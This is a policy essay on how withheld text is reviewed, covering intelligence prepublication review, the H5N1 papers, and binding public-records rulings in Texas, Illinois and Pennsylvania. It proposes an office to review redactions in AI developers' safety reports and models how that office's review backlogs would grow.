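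These arguments justify review better than they justify slow review. The plaintiffs had challenged the whole system rather than a particular decision, and such challenges are much harder to win. Niemeyer noted that the agencies had set target times and that the plaintiffs had identified only a few books that were reviewed late. He didn't decide whether those delays were acceptable, but he acknowledged that a long delay could hold back lawful speech until only historians cared about it.

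The Knight Institute also objects that the system can do little against deliberate leakers, because they don't submit their manuscripts. The system catches mistakes by people who are trying to comply. Catching those mistakes is worthwhile, but it is a weak reason to require review for someone who never held a high-level clearance or who left the government decades ago.

### Reform since the ruling

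In 2017, Congress's intelligence committees told the Director of National Intelligence to write a common policy for reviewing manuscripts before publication that would produce "timely, reasoned, and impartial decisions". In November 2018, the director's office said the policy was still unfinished, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018). The office issued Intelligence Community Directive 711, which set out the policy, on July 12, 2024.

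Intelligence Community Directive 711 applies to writing that a "fully-informed person" with access to the relevant intelligence might reasonably think contains or derives from that intelligence. After agencies asked what that phrase meant, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued its *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* (2025). The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, published an article welcoming the uniform standard and the new transparency rules but regretting the lack of a hard deadline, perhaps the most important reform.

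The Knight Institute proposed review deadlines of 3 days for texts under 1,500 words, 14 days for texts up to 10,000 words and 30 days for anything longer. If an agency missed its deadline, it would lose the right to punish the author for publishing. Without such a penalty, whether an agency meets its target depends on how many reviewers it employs. The Pentagon's review office, DOPSR, tells authors that books are taking "several months" because submissions have increased.

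### The bird-flu papers

In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, mainly in Wisconsin. Both teams had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

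The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. The board could only give advice. It unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The NIH announced the recommendation on December 20, 2011.

The board said in a statement printed in both journals early in 2012 that the possible harm was unusually great. A person, group or government could use the details to make a similar virus, and a pandemic would spread beyond the place where it started. Board members thought this risk outweighed the benefits of full publication. Many flu researchers disagreed and wanted the list of mutations published so that laboratories could look for them in viruses from poultry and patients.

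The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012, to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions. The board changed its position partly because of new information. Fouchier made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died, whereas early accounts had suggested the virus was both highly contagious and highly lethal. The board concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and heard evidence that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance.

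The government accepted the advice on April 20. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, more than four months after the December announcement. *Science* published Fouchier's in its June 22 issue, about six months after the announcement. Both teams had submitted their papers in August 2011, but ordinary editing and peer review took up some of the time before and after the security reviews.

### No way to share the missing methods

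Under the December plan, the journals would publish shortened papers, and the government would set up a way to give scientists and health officials access to the full methods if they needed them. *Science* said its cooperation would depend on that access, which the government never provided.

Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva on February 16 and 17, 2012, discussed the practical problems of limiting the full papers to approved readers. Someone would have to hold the papers, decide who qualified to read them and set the conditions. The list of readers would be long and span many countries, because the people with the best claim included laboratory staff where H5N1 was circulating. Somebody on a long list would probably pass the papers on, but a shorter list would leave out people who could use the information to detect an outbreak. The participants, who included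 both lead researchers, agreed that no such system could be ready soon enough and favored full publication after a delay.

The law also made sharing harder. American export controls generally exempt published research, but a researcher who agrees to withhold technical details may need a license to send them abroad. A federal office that held the papers might also have received Freedom of Information Act requests for them. Dutch officials treated even sending Fouchier's revised manuscript to *Science* as an export, and issued a license for it on April 27.

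By then, withholding the information could only have slowed its spread. Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in September 2011, and editors, peer reviewers and colleagues had seen drafts. The government had funded the work without first deciding what it would do if the result was dangerous. On March 29, 2012, it issued a policy directing agencies to check the research they fund for such risks, which gives officials a chance to act before there is a manuscript.

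The board had different text and more information for its second vote, so that vote doesn't prove the first was wrong. Fouchier also corrected a frightening misunderstanding because of the board's review. But one of the dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to the NIH that the choice of speakers at the March meeting had favored publication. If he was right, the failure to build a sharing system may have affected the outcome more than the new evidence did, because without one the board had to choose between telling everyone and almost no one.

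### Who gets the blame

Security reviewers have more reason to remove a passage than to clear it, because clearing one that exposes an informant may end a career and perhaps a life. If they remove a harmless passage, the author is annoyed and few other people ever know. "There's no disincentive to over redact," the lawyer Kel McClanahan told Federal News Network after the appeals court's ruling.

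Some caution is right because an agency can release a withheld passage later but can't recall a published one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a harmful release would do 50 times as much damage as needlessly withholding a useful passage. A reviewer who gave full weight to both kinds of damage would withhold a passage if the chance of harm was above about 2%. If the reviewer felt only a tenth of the damage from needless withholding, the cutoff would fall to about 0.2%. A reviewer acting in good faith could therefore remove far too much.

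Immerman's book is a rare case in which the result is known. He appealed and eventually published about 80% of what the agencies had first redacted. One book can't establish a general rate, especially since authors who expect to win are more likely to appeal. Still, those passages would have stayed secret if he had accepted the initial redactions, as Edgar did. Edgar disagreed with some of the redactions in his own book but didn't want to delay it further or damage his relationship with the reviewers, who would also read his next one.

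The bird-flu board faced different pressures from an agency reviewer. Its members were outside experts with main careers elsewhere, they gave public reasons, and flu researchers around the world told them loudly what harm their first decision would do. Readers rarely raise such objections with an agency reviewer because they don't know what is missing. Authors may also struggle to contest redactions because the CIA doesn't have to give them reasons, according to the complaint on Justia.

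Authors also censor themselves before any reviewer sees their work. Edgar said that the delay and uncertainty had discouraged him from writing some pieces and made him write others differently. Fallon turned down invitations to write articles. These are the plaintiffs' own accounts, but the appeals court found them plausible enough to let the case go forward, and held that such self-censorship is a real injury. Nobody can say how much of it there is, because it leaves no redactions and doesn't appear in agency statistics.

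Publishing hazardous details from AI test reports can also cause irreversible harm, but the author's interests are different. Snepp, Edgar and Fouchier all wanted to publish, and their impatience countered the reviewers' caution. An AI developer may be content to have a passage about a failed safeguard removed. If an outside reviewer also fears being blamed for a release, neither has much reason to argue for publication. Someone else would have to make that argument, and the developer would have to settle who may read the withheld text before removing it. For the bird-flu papers, the American government tried to settle this only after the board had advised withholding the methods.

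## Outside offices whose opinions on withholding are binding

In Texas, Illinois and Pennsylvania, a state office can order a government agency to release information it wants to withhold. The agency must obey unless a court overturns the order. METR has no such power over Anthropic's redactions, and a security reviewer can only remove text from a manuscript.

| | Texas | Illinois | Pennsylvania |
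|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Attorney general's Open Records Division | Public Access Counselor, in the attorney general's office | Office of Open Records |
| Who asks for a decision | The agency, before it withholds anything | The requester, after a refusal | The requester, after a refusal |
| Time allowed | 45 business days | 60 days for a binding opinion, plus up to 30 business days | 30 days |
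| Latest yearly figures | About 43,600 rulings (2023) | 6,080 requests for review, 16 binding opinions (2025) | 3,970 appeals, 3,738 decisions (2025) |

### Texas: permission before withholding

A Texas agency normally can't withhold a record on its own authority. To refuse part of a request, it must ask the attorney general for a ruling, and it has 10 business days to do so. It has to explain which legal exceptions apply and send the records or a sample of them. A presentation by the Texas City Attorneys Association (2025) advises city lawyers to show that the records meet every element of the exception rather than just cite the law. The requester can also send comments, and if the records contain a company's information, the company can argue for keeping it secret.

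Section 552.306 of the state's Government Code then gives the attorney general 45 business days, or about nine weeks, to rule. The office can extend this by 10 business days.

If an agency asks for a ruling too late, the records are generally presumed to be public, according to an archived copy of the Texas Attorney General's *How to Request Public Information*. The main limit on this penalty, explained in *Erosion Through Exceptions* (Quintero and Kirwin, 2024), is that the agency loses only its "permissive" exceptions, which it could have waived anyway. It keeps the mandatory ones, which protect information such as child abuse investigations and police officers' home addresses. Quintero and Kirwin, who wrote for a think tank that wants fewer exceptions, count at least 75 of both kinds.

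The attorney general's staff read the disputed text, though often only a sample. In one ruling, the Texas Attorney General's office said it assumes the sample is representative of the other records. That assumption makes sense for a thousand police reports that each contain a date of birth, but it would work badly for an AI risk report with five redactions on different subjects, because reading four harmless passages wouldn't show whether the fifth was harmless.

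The office can issue a "previous determination", which lets an agency keep withholding the same kind of information without asking again. A 2026 Texas Attorney General ruling mentions two that a sheriff's office already had, one of them covering the birth dates of living people. Lawyers study past rulings to learn which arguments succeed, and the office must now keep rulings in a searchable public database.

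The number of rulings has grown quickly. JD Supra reported a then-record 30,939 in the year to August 2018, and attributed the volume partly to agencies deferring more to the interests of companies and other third parties after a decision by the state supreme court. The Texas Attorney General's website lists 2023 rulings numbered up to 43,569, or roughly 170 per working day. These totals don't measure wrongful secrecy, because an agency often has to request a ruling even when it is plainly entitled to withhold the information.

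Rulings bind the agency, but it can challenge them in court. On July 1, 2019, the Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality for records about its assessment of the cancer risk from ethylene oxide, an industrial chemical. The attorney general ruled that September that the commission had missed its deadline for seeking a ruling. The commission sued less than two weeks later, according to Notice Registry. Smith's *Deadline Under the PIA, SCOTX Clarifies the Clock* describes almost seven years of litigation over whether the commission had asked in time. The state's supreme court decided in April 2026 that the commission had met the deadline, and sent the case back to the trial court, which must still decide whether the commission can withhold the records.

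### Illinois: a power the office rarely uses

In Illinois, the agency makes the first decision. If it refuses a request, the requester has 60 days to ask the Public Access Counselor for a review. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0069*, in force since January 2024, sets out the procedure:

1. The counselor drops the case if the complaint is unfounded. Otherwise, the counselor forwards it to the agency within 7 business days and lists the records needed for the review.
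2. The agency has 7 business days to send those records. If it doesn't, the attorney general can issue a subpoena. The counselor may not show the records to the requester or anyone else in the public.
3. The agency can defend its refusal. The requester receives a copy of the defense without any confidential details and can reply.
4. The attorney general issues a binding opinion within the time limit, or chooses to resolve the dispute in some other way. Nobody can challenge that choice in court.

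After a binding opinion against it, the agency must either comply immediately or ask a court to review the decision.

The Illinois Attorney General's *Public Access Counselor Annual Report* (2026) lists 6,080 requests for review in 2025, of which 5,592 concerned records and the rest public meetings. The attorney general issued 13 binding opinions about records, one for every 430 records requests. The office also resolved hundreds of disputes through negotiation and non-binding letters.

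In one of the 13 opinions, the office reviewed redactions to questionnaires that four police officers had completed as witnesses. Prosecutors in Cook County had removed the officers' names and their answers about past arrests, charges and convictions, citing three exemptions. The office checked each exemption against the text and found that none applied. The answers were facts that did not reveal internal deliberations, and they contained no legal strategy. They also bore directly on the officers' public duties, which outweighed the privacy claim. The office could not have been confident in the first two findings if it had seen only the redacted copies. The prosecutors then released the questionnaires without redactions.

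Workload is one reason that binding opinions are rare. The Chicago Daily Law Bulletin (2019) reported that the office had 12 attorneys. It has hired more since, but even 24 attorneys would have had about 250 new requests each in 2025. An index published by the Illinois Attorney General shows between 10 and 18 binding opinions a year since 2017, while requests rose by 60% between 2023 and 2025. The office seems able to write only a limited number of opinions a year, however many disputes it receives.

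The deadline makes this worse, because an office that misses it can send only a non-binding letter. Caution also plays a part. The attorney general's chief of staff told ProPublica in 2018 that the office was "exceedingly careful" about binding opinions because losing in court would damage its credibility. A court had overturned only one by then. The office said it chose cases of broad public interest, but ProPublica found that it also used binding opinions for some of the most obvious violations, such as requests that were never answered.

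An office can sometimes get results without issuing a binding order. Of the 26,000 cases the counselor's office had closed by August 2018, 28% ended without a formal ruling, usually because the agency responded once the counselor became involved. This depends on the agency believing that an order might follow.

An agency may keep withholding records if it no longer expects a binding opinion, as happened in Larry Young's case. Young wanted police records about the death of his daughter, Molly, in 2012. In June 2015, more than a year after he appealed, the counselor's office agreed with him but issued only non-binding rulings. A lawyer for the city of Carbondale wrote that the office had missed its 60-day limit for a binding opinion, and the police still refused to release all the records. Young filed a new request and appealed again. In February 2016, the attorney general issued a binding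 opinion that repeated the earlier arguments, and the state police gave Young the photographs he had asked for.

According to ProPublica, most cases closed within two months, but more than 3,800 took over a year and about 500 took over four years. One of the longest began in 2011, when an Associated Press reporter asked for the names of young people hired under a state jobs program. The office ruled for him in July 2018, without issuing a binding order. The agency complied that October, according to the Associated Press' *Illinois attorney general hopefuls pledge records access* (2018). The total number of open requests peaked at 2,911 before 2019 and fell to 1,523 within two years of a new attorney general taking office, according to Petersen's *Government accountability on 'back burner' as AG makes 'excuses,' legislator says* (2024). Growth in requests since then may have reversed some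 of that progress.

Agencies seem to obey binding opinions much more often than non-binding ones. The 2025 annual report describes seven binding opinions about records, and agencies complied with all of them, although the report presents these as success stories. The Better Government Association, an Illinois watchdog group, found that many public bodies had ignored non-binding rulings without consequence. ProPublica found that agencies had sometimes ignored binding ones too.

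A binding opinion applies only to the requester and the agency involved, but the office uses its earlier decisions to settle new disputes. When the city of Peru, Illinois, withheld the name of a festival donor, the office sent the city copies of past letters about donors' names, and the city released the name.

### Pennsylvania: a decision within 30 days

Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records must issue a binding decision on an appeal, even a difficult one. A requester has 15 business days to appeal a refusal, and the office must then decide within 30 days, according to Project Paper Trail's *PA Public Records* (2026). The requester can agree to give it longer. If the office misses the deadline, the appeal counts as denied, which lets the requester go to court.

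The Pennsylvania Office of Open Records' *2025 Annual Report* records 3,970 appeals and 3,738 decisions, or 94 decisions for every 100 appeals. Requesters withdraw some appeals, and others are still pending at year's end. The report names 24 employees besides the summer interns, or about 156 decisions per employee named. The office can decide this many partly because many appeals are simple. Agencies argued 839 times that they did not have the records or that the records did not belong to them, which was by far the most common issue.

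The office ruled at least partly for the requester, or the requester withdrew, in 34% of appeals against local agencies and 25% of appeals against state agencies. It denied 20% of the local appeals and 36% of the state appeals. The office counts withdrawals as successes because only a requester can withdraw an appeal, although some requesters may give up. It dismissed many other appeals because they were early, late or incomplete.

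The office also offers mediation, in which a staff member helps the two sides reach an agreement. Of the mediations completed in 2025, 78% succeeded. Either side can leave at any time and return to the ordinary appeal, so an agency can't use mediation to avoid a ruling.

The office's appeals officers can read disputed records in private but often rely on an agency's sworn description of them. That may be enough for a routine police report. But if the office relied on an AI developer's sworn description of a redacted paragraph, it would depend on the developer almost as much as the public does.

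People went to court over about 5% of the office's 2025 decisions, in 213 filings. This could mean that most agencies and requesters accept the decisions, but many requesters are private citizens who may not be able to afford a lawyer. When the office published its annual report, 77% of those filings were still pending. Court challenges can delay access even when the office decides quickly, as in an older dispute over postal and absentee ballots from the 2022 primary election. The office granted William Towne access to the ballots, but a county court partly reversed that decision in March 2024, and a higher court did not rule on his appeal until March 2026 (Wolf, 2026).

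Appeals rose by 23% from 2024 to 2025. The office's director, Liz Wagenseller, wanted lawmakers to address "unverified use" of AI in records requests but not ban it, because it had helped many citizens through a complicated process (WPSU, 2026). An office that reviewed AI companies' redactions would probably get AI-written objections too, and it would need a quick way to dismiss those without substance.

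The Pennsylvania Office of Open Records has little recent practice with trade-secret claims, the kind AI developers make most often. Trade secrets are not among the ten exemptions that its report says agencies raised most in 2025. The tenth came up 26 times, so agencies claimed trade secrets at most 26 times that year. By April 2025, the office had counted 359 appeals in total that involved the trade-secret exemption.

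### The panel for classified records

If a federal agency refuses to declassify a document and rejects an internal appeal, the requester can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which President Clinton created in 1995. Senior officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor's staff sit on the panel under a 2009 executive order. They can read the full document, and the agency must follow their decision unless the President changes it.

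In its first two decades, the panel released additional text from roughly three in four of the documents it decided. This suggests that officials who handle secrets for a living will overrule colleagues when they can see the whole text and are asked to decide. It doesn't show that agencies wrongly withhold three-quarters of what people ask for, because requesters probably chose their strongest cases to appeal. The panel publishes its decisions, so agencies and later requesters can learn what it no longer considers secret.

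The panel has no firm deadline, its members have other jobs, and requesters have often waited years. Pennsylvania's office processes cases faster but lacks the panel's expertise in judging dangerous details.

### No AI law creates such an office

None of the AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union lets an outside office order a developer to restore redacted text in a public safety document. New York's original 2025 text would have let officials read a developer's safety protocol with almost nothing removed, but not publish it. The European Commission can overrule a company's claim of confidentiality, but only in proceedings that could lead to a fine. The closest thing to a binding opinion is Margoni and King's proposal that an authority rule on each claim of secrecy under the AI Act.

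The Illinois attorney general's office already has part of what a binding system would need. It will receive redacted audit reports on AI developers from 2028, and it houses the Public Access Counselor, whose staff read withheld records every day. But the counselor can rule only on records that public bodies hold. The developer will keep the full audit report, so the counselor could not rule on the redacted passages.

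### What an office for AI redactions would need

Public-records laws rest on the idea that officials work for the public. The Texas law states that the people "do not give their public servants the right to decide" what is good for them to know. A private company owes the public no such general duty, so a legislature would have to pass a statute giving the office its authority.

The state AI laws already permit only necessary redactions. A legislature could build on them by letting an outside office, instead of the developer, decide what is necessary. This would not give the public a right to a company's other files. The office would have no authority over Anthropic's risk reports unless the law covered them too.

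The office would need the full text and shouldn't have to sue for it. Illinois gives agencies 7 business days to hand it over and backs the deadline with a subpoena, which seems a reasonable model. Readers should be able to object to a redaction without proving what it hides, and the developer should have to justify the redaction. The office should also be able to start a case itself, because readers can find very little to object to in a public note such as "public safety considerations".

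An AI office would need more options than ordering or refusing publication. In February 2025, the Illinois counselor reviewed emails from which the governor's office had withheld the attachments and their titles. The counselor agreed that the attachments could stay secret but found no basis for hiding the titles, and the governor's office released the titles. An AI office could similarly leave an appendix redacted but require the developer to publish its title and length and state whether the report's conclusions rely on it.

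Suppose the developer blacked out the entire invented paragraph discussed earlier, citing public safety, and a reader objected. The office would ask the developer for the text and its reasons, and invite Larkfield Biosecurity, the testing firm, to argue for keeping its name secret. A staff biologist would confirm that the laboratory step is dangerous. The office could then order the developer to restore the test scores, which pose no danger, and to give the growth in computing power as a range. The step would remain secret, and the firm's name might too if the statute protected information covered by an existing contract. The developer could appeal before publishing anything.

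In Illinois, a public body that releases records in accordance with an attorney general's opinion is immune from liability for doing so. The same rule in an AI law would help with the contract problem, because Larkfield could not sue the developer for obeying an order to name it.

Under a useful Texas rule, an agency that misses its deadline loses its permissive exceptions. Similarly, a developer that failed to justify a trade-secret redaction in time could lose the claim, but redactions for public safety should survive a missed deadline. The office's decisions should be binding even when the office misses its own deadline. In Illinois, a late decision is only advisory, which rewards agencies for waiting.

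**Technical expertise.** Lawyers can decide most public-records cases alone, since many concern birth dates, police reports and missing paperwork. An AI office would need biologists, security engineers and people who have trained large models. It could borrow some from government testing bodies such as CAISI, as the declassification panel draws on other agencies. Staff from AI companies would know the subject best, but someone who hoped to return to a developer might hesitate to rule against it. The office could exclude them from cases about former employers and limit how soon they could go back.

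The office would also need independence from its own government. Bruce Rushton, a journalist quoted by ProPublica, objected that the Illinois attorney general's office rules on the records of agencies it also represents in court. An AI office could face a similar conflict if its government bought models from a developer and wanted to keep details of that work secret.

**Secure handling.** Illinois forbids the counselor to disclose the records it collects and exempts its copies from public-records requests. An AI office would need both protections. Its specialists could read the most dangerous passages on the developer's premises. The developer could send training methods to the office over a secure system, because a leak of those would mainly hurt the developer.

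**Appeals.** Developers and readers should both be able to appeal in court. An order to publish should wait until the court has ruled, because publication can't be undone, but the delay gives developers a reason to appeal even a weak case. The Texas pollution dispute shows how long such a delay can last. A legislature could require courts to hear these appeals quickly and developers to publish everything that isn't in dispute in the meantime. The judge would also need to read the withheld passage in private.

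### Objections to binding opinions

The trade-secret objection has some constitutional basis. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. If the government promises to keep it secret and then reveals it, the owner may be entitled to compensation. But Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted when companies already had notice under the law that the government might disclose it. An AI law that set out its disclosure rules in advance would be easier to defend than one that reopened old redactions.

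The comparison is imperfect because Monsanto handed over its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, while the AI laws don't require a license to release a model. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led to the publication of each cigarette brand's ingredients, because it took the companies' trade secrets without compensation. A court might view an order to publish a training recipe the same way. An order to publish a test score, or a rough range for computing power, would take much less from the company, and an office would rarely need to order more than that.

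Developers could also argue that an order to publish forces them to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government has some freedom to make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. But in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. It found that these parts probably compelled companies to express views on contested subjects.

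Safety reports contain facts, such as the number of questions in a test and the share a model got right, and opinions, such as whether the risk of catastrophe is "very low". A developer could reasonably object if an office dictated its opinions. The office should therefore restore only facts the developer has already written down, and leave the developer free to explain why it disagrees about their importance. This wouldn't remove the legal risk, since a court could decide that reports about catastrophic AI risk are controversial as a whole. An office that could forbid publication would face a different free-speech problem, so the office's orders should only add text.

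The most serious practical objection is that developers would write less. A company can now record a failed safeguard in its report and redact the paragraph, so employees and outside reviewers may still see it. If an office could order the paragraph published, the company's lawyers might advise leaving it out of the report. Pennsylvania's office faces a similar problem whenever an agency says it has no such record. The office can ask how the agency searched, but it can't release a record that doesn't exist.

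Stricter rules about content would reduce the incentive to omit things. New York already requires safety frameworks to describe the developer's approach "in detail", and a law could also list the test results that every model report must contain. The office would then treat a missing result like a redaction and ask the developer to justify it. It would still need access to the test records to notice a missing result, which is more intrusive than reading a few redacted paragraphs. Without that access, binding opinions would probably work best for documents that developers have to write in detail for another reason, such as the full model reports that go to the EU's AI Office.

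## How review backlogs grow, and what they would mean for AI documents

If a reviewing office receives more cases than it decides, its backlog grows by the difference. A new case has to wait for the cases ahead of it, so its wait in weeks is roughly the backlog divided by the number of cases the office decides each week. A small shortfall can therefore lead to a long wait within a year or two, even if the office works steadily.

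### A worked example

Suppose 10 developers each publish 12 documents a year, with 5 redactions in each, and a new office must rule on every redaction. The office receives 600 cases a year. If it decides 10 a week, it completes 520 a year, and the queue grows by 80. After two years, 160 cases are waiting, and a new case waits about 16 weeks for a decision.

These numbers are invented, although Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report did have five redactions. Ten decisions a week may be optimistic. At five redactions each, that means finishing two documents a week. METR's fastest review took about four weeks, so an office working at that speed would need about eight reviews under way at once. But METR was judging the whole argument of each report, and an office that looked only at the redactions should be quicker.

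Sixteen weeks is a long time in the AI industry. The research group Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into an index of how capable AI models are. From February 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4 lost first place, through June 2026, 17 models led the index, for a median of about seven weeks each. The example office's wait would exceed seven weeks in less than eleven months. After two years, the lead would typically change twice before the office ruled on a redaction. A late ruling could still be useful, because Epoch AI counts even a tiny gain in score as a change of leader and customers keep using older models. But it would come too late for anyone deciding whether to adopt the model when it was new.

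The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cases a year | Decisions a year | Waiting after two years | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 600 | 520 | 160 | 16 weeks |
| 11 developers | 660 | 520 | 280 | 28 weeks |
| 6 redactions per document | 720 | 520 | 400 | 40 weeks |
| 4 redactions per document | 480 | 520 | No lasting queue | Short |
| 9 decisions a week | 600 | 468 | 264 | 29 weeks |
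| 12 decisions a week | 600 | 624 | No lasting queue | Short if cases arrive evenly |
| Office opens six months late | 600 | 520 | 460 | 46 weeks |

Adding one more developer increases the work by 10% but the wait by 75%, because the office was already too small and every extra case joins the queue. A 10% increase in documents or redactions would have the same effect. The number of redactions is probably the hardest to predict, and developers control it. A company that splits one long redaction into three, or redacts more text out of caution after a leak, could overwhelm an office that had been keeping up.

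A late start would also create a lasting backlog. If the law took effect six months before the office opened, 300 cases would be waiting on its first day. Even at 12 decisions a week, the backlog would shrink by only 24 cases a year and take more than 12 years to clear. The office would do better to hire extra reviewers for the first year.

Being able to decide as many cases as arrive on average isn't enough either, because cases arrive in bunches. In a standard queueing model, where documents arrive at random times and decisions vary in length, an office that could decide 12 redactions a week would still take about six and a half weeks on average to rule on one, including the time spent on the decision itself. If it could decide 15 a week, the average would fall to about six days. The office would be idle almost a quarter of the time, and a legislature looking for savings might mistake that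 spare capacity for waste.

### Federal information requests in the United States

US federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 Freedom of Information Act requests in the year to September 2025 and processed a record 1,635,055, according to the US Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). The shortfall was 72,142 requests, and the backlog of late requests grew by nearly the same number, 72,615. It reached 339,671, 27% more than a year earlier and over three times the figure for 2015.

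The Department of Homeland Security accounted for half of the backlog and more than half of the increase in requests. But 72 of the 117 agencies reported fewer than 100 late requests. The State Department's backlog grew from more than 21,000 requests to more than 27,000, according to the news outlet NOTUS.

The equivalent of 5,628 full-time staff handled requests in 2024, but only 4,823 did in 2025. Each processed about 339 requests in 2025, 27% more than the year before. At that rate, the government would have needed about 5,036 staff to keep up with demand, fewer than it had in 2024. The extra speed may have depended on the kind of requests that came in, since agencies closed almost half for procedural or administrative reasons, most often because they found no records. Still, the figures suggest that the government could have kept the backlog from growing if it had kept its 2024 staff.

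Simple requests took 49 days on average, up from 44. But these averages cover only finished cases. The average time to decide an appeal within an agency fell slightly in 2025, from 97 days to 94, while the backlog of appeals more than doubled to 11,652. Homeland Security received 20,664 appeals and processed 12,707. It reported an average of 44 days per appeal, but at its 2025 pace it would need about 33 weeks to decide just the appeals it added to its queue that year.

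### Britain and Australia

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) rules on complaints about refused information requests, and public bodies must obey its decisions unless they appeal. Before the pandemic it had about 1,250 cases open at a time, according to Local Government Lawyer. By August 2021 it had 2,317, including complaints about environmental information, according to the blog *From Morgan to Frankie*.

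ICO's *Director's update* (2024) reported that the office had since cleared its Covid-related backlog, had closed 96% of the year's cases within six months, and had only one case more than a year old. The average time to close a complaint fell from 134 days in 2021/22 to 76 in 2025/26, according to a minister's reply in Parallel Parliament's *Freedom of Information* (2026). The update thanks the staff but does not explain how they cleared the backlog. It describes giving some cases priority, and plans for simpler procedures and more informal settlements, but these mostly came after the backlog was cleared.

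The office's caseload was already creeping up again in 2024, when it received more than 8,000 complaints and closed about 7,700. In 2025/26 it received more than 10,000, an increase of over 40%, according to Local Government Lawyer. Civil Service World's *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (2026) reports that the office says it lacks the resources for "unprecedented" demand.

The ICO is further behind on its other main job, handling complaints about the misuse of personal data. At the end of March 2026 it had 31,321 open complaints, including those not yet overdue, compared with 16,454 a year earlier. In the final quarter of 2025/26 it answered 23.2% within 90 days, against a target of 80% (ICO's *Performance and Impact Report Q4 2025/26* (2026)).

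Appeals to Scotland's own information commissioner rose even faster, from 593 to 1,084 in a year, while the office closed only 14% more cases. The Scottish Information Commissioner's *Open Update* (2026) attributes part of the rise to appeals written with the help of AI. Only 1% of people who request information in Scotland appeal, so one more appeal per hundred requesters would double the office's work. An AI redaction office that accepted objections from readers would face the same risk.

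The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) had 2,413 reviews of information decisions pending on June 30, 2026, of which 1,021 were more than a year old. These totals include cases that are not late. From April to June, the office received 817 applications for review and finalized 500 reviews, so the queue grew by 317 (OAIC, *Caseload reports 2025-26*). Demand was the main cause. From July 2025 to March 2026, applications were 46% higher than in the same months a year earlier, but finalized reviews were only 7% higher (OAIC). The office was also expected to manage with 30% fewer staff, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition named an oversight priority by Australian information commissioner*.

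The average time to finalize a review fell from 13.5 months in 2024–25 to 7.0 in 2025–26, even though the office would take over 14 months to clear its pending cases at the latest quarter's rate. Both can be true because the office doesn't take cases in order. It finalized 71% of the year's completed cases within four months, while 118 cases from 2022 were still open in June 2026. If an AI office worked this way, it could rule quickly on a supplier's name, leave a disputed safeguard test for years, and still publish a short average review time.

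### Who bears the delay

The harm from a 16-week queue depends on what readers can see during the wait. Some systems publish none of a document until its review is finished, as the European Medicines Agency does with trial reports. Under that rule, a model report due on release day would appear almost four months late. If the law also delayed the model, the developer would lose sales, which would give it a strong reason to redact less and to support a bigger budget for the office. If the developer could sell the model during the review, the delay would harm only readers.

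Readers lose much less if the redacted document appears at once and only the disputed passages stay hidden during review. But a developer with something embarrassing to hide benefits from a slow review office. The developer has no reason to answer the office's questions quickly, and every doubtful redaction it adds makes the queue longer.

A legislature could reverse this by requiring each passage to be released on a fixed date unless the reviewer has objected. The developer would then want to send its evidence early, but some text could become public before any official had read it. Suppose the office in the example had eight weeks to decide each case. The wait would reach eight weeks after one year, and from then on about 80 passages a year would become public without a decision. If one in 20 of those contained instructions for causing mass harm, the law would release about four sets of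 such instructions a year.

Release by default suits trade secrets best, since a mistake costs the developer money rather than endangering the public. Destroying a genuine secret because an office was slow would still be harsh, and a court might order compensation. The law should therefore require that the developer be warned well before the release date, as the EPA does before it discloses a chemical company's claimed secrets, with enough time to ask a judge for a delay.

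Hazardous details should stay redacted until a qualified reviewer clears them, however long that takes, but the rest of the document should be published on time. Delaying the whole document is justified only if the developer might have failed to redact something dangerous, which an office that examines only marked redactions would miss.

Developers might label trade secrets as hazards to avoid the fixed date. To stop this, the office could check the label as soon as a case arrives and leave the full decision for later. A biologist can probably tell within an hour whether a paragraph describes a pathogen or a pricing agreement.

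### Deadlines

Deadlines alone do little to relieve a staff shortage. Federal agencies must normally answer requests within 20 working days, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances, and all 339,671 backlogged requests had passed that limit.

A deadline can also become less effective once an agency has missed it. Agencies have 10 calendar days to decide whether to grant a request for faster processing. They met this limit for 91% of such requests in 2025, but the average decision took 25 days. If that average weights every request equally, the late decisions must have taken at least six months on average. The office should report how long its late cases take, because the share decided on time would not show this.

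British central government met its deadline for 89% of requests in the first three months of 2026, according to *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). It received 10% fewer requests than a year earlier, which probably helped. Outside pressure may also have helped some public bodies. The ICO issued eight enforcement notices in 2025/26 over backlogs that affected almost 2,500 requests. An AI office would need a similar supervisor, since it could hardly be relied on to penalize itself.

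Some laws set an automatic outcome when an agency misses a deadline, but this can simply move the backlog to another reviewer. In Australia, if an agency doesn't answer in time, the law treats the request as refused, and the requester can take the case to the information commissioner. These cases have become so common that the commissioner's office, the OAIC, made them one of its priorities for 2026. Pennsylvania also treats a late appeal decision as a denial, which leaves the requester to go to court. In Texas, by contrast, the penalty for asking for a ruling too late falls on the agency that caused the delay.

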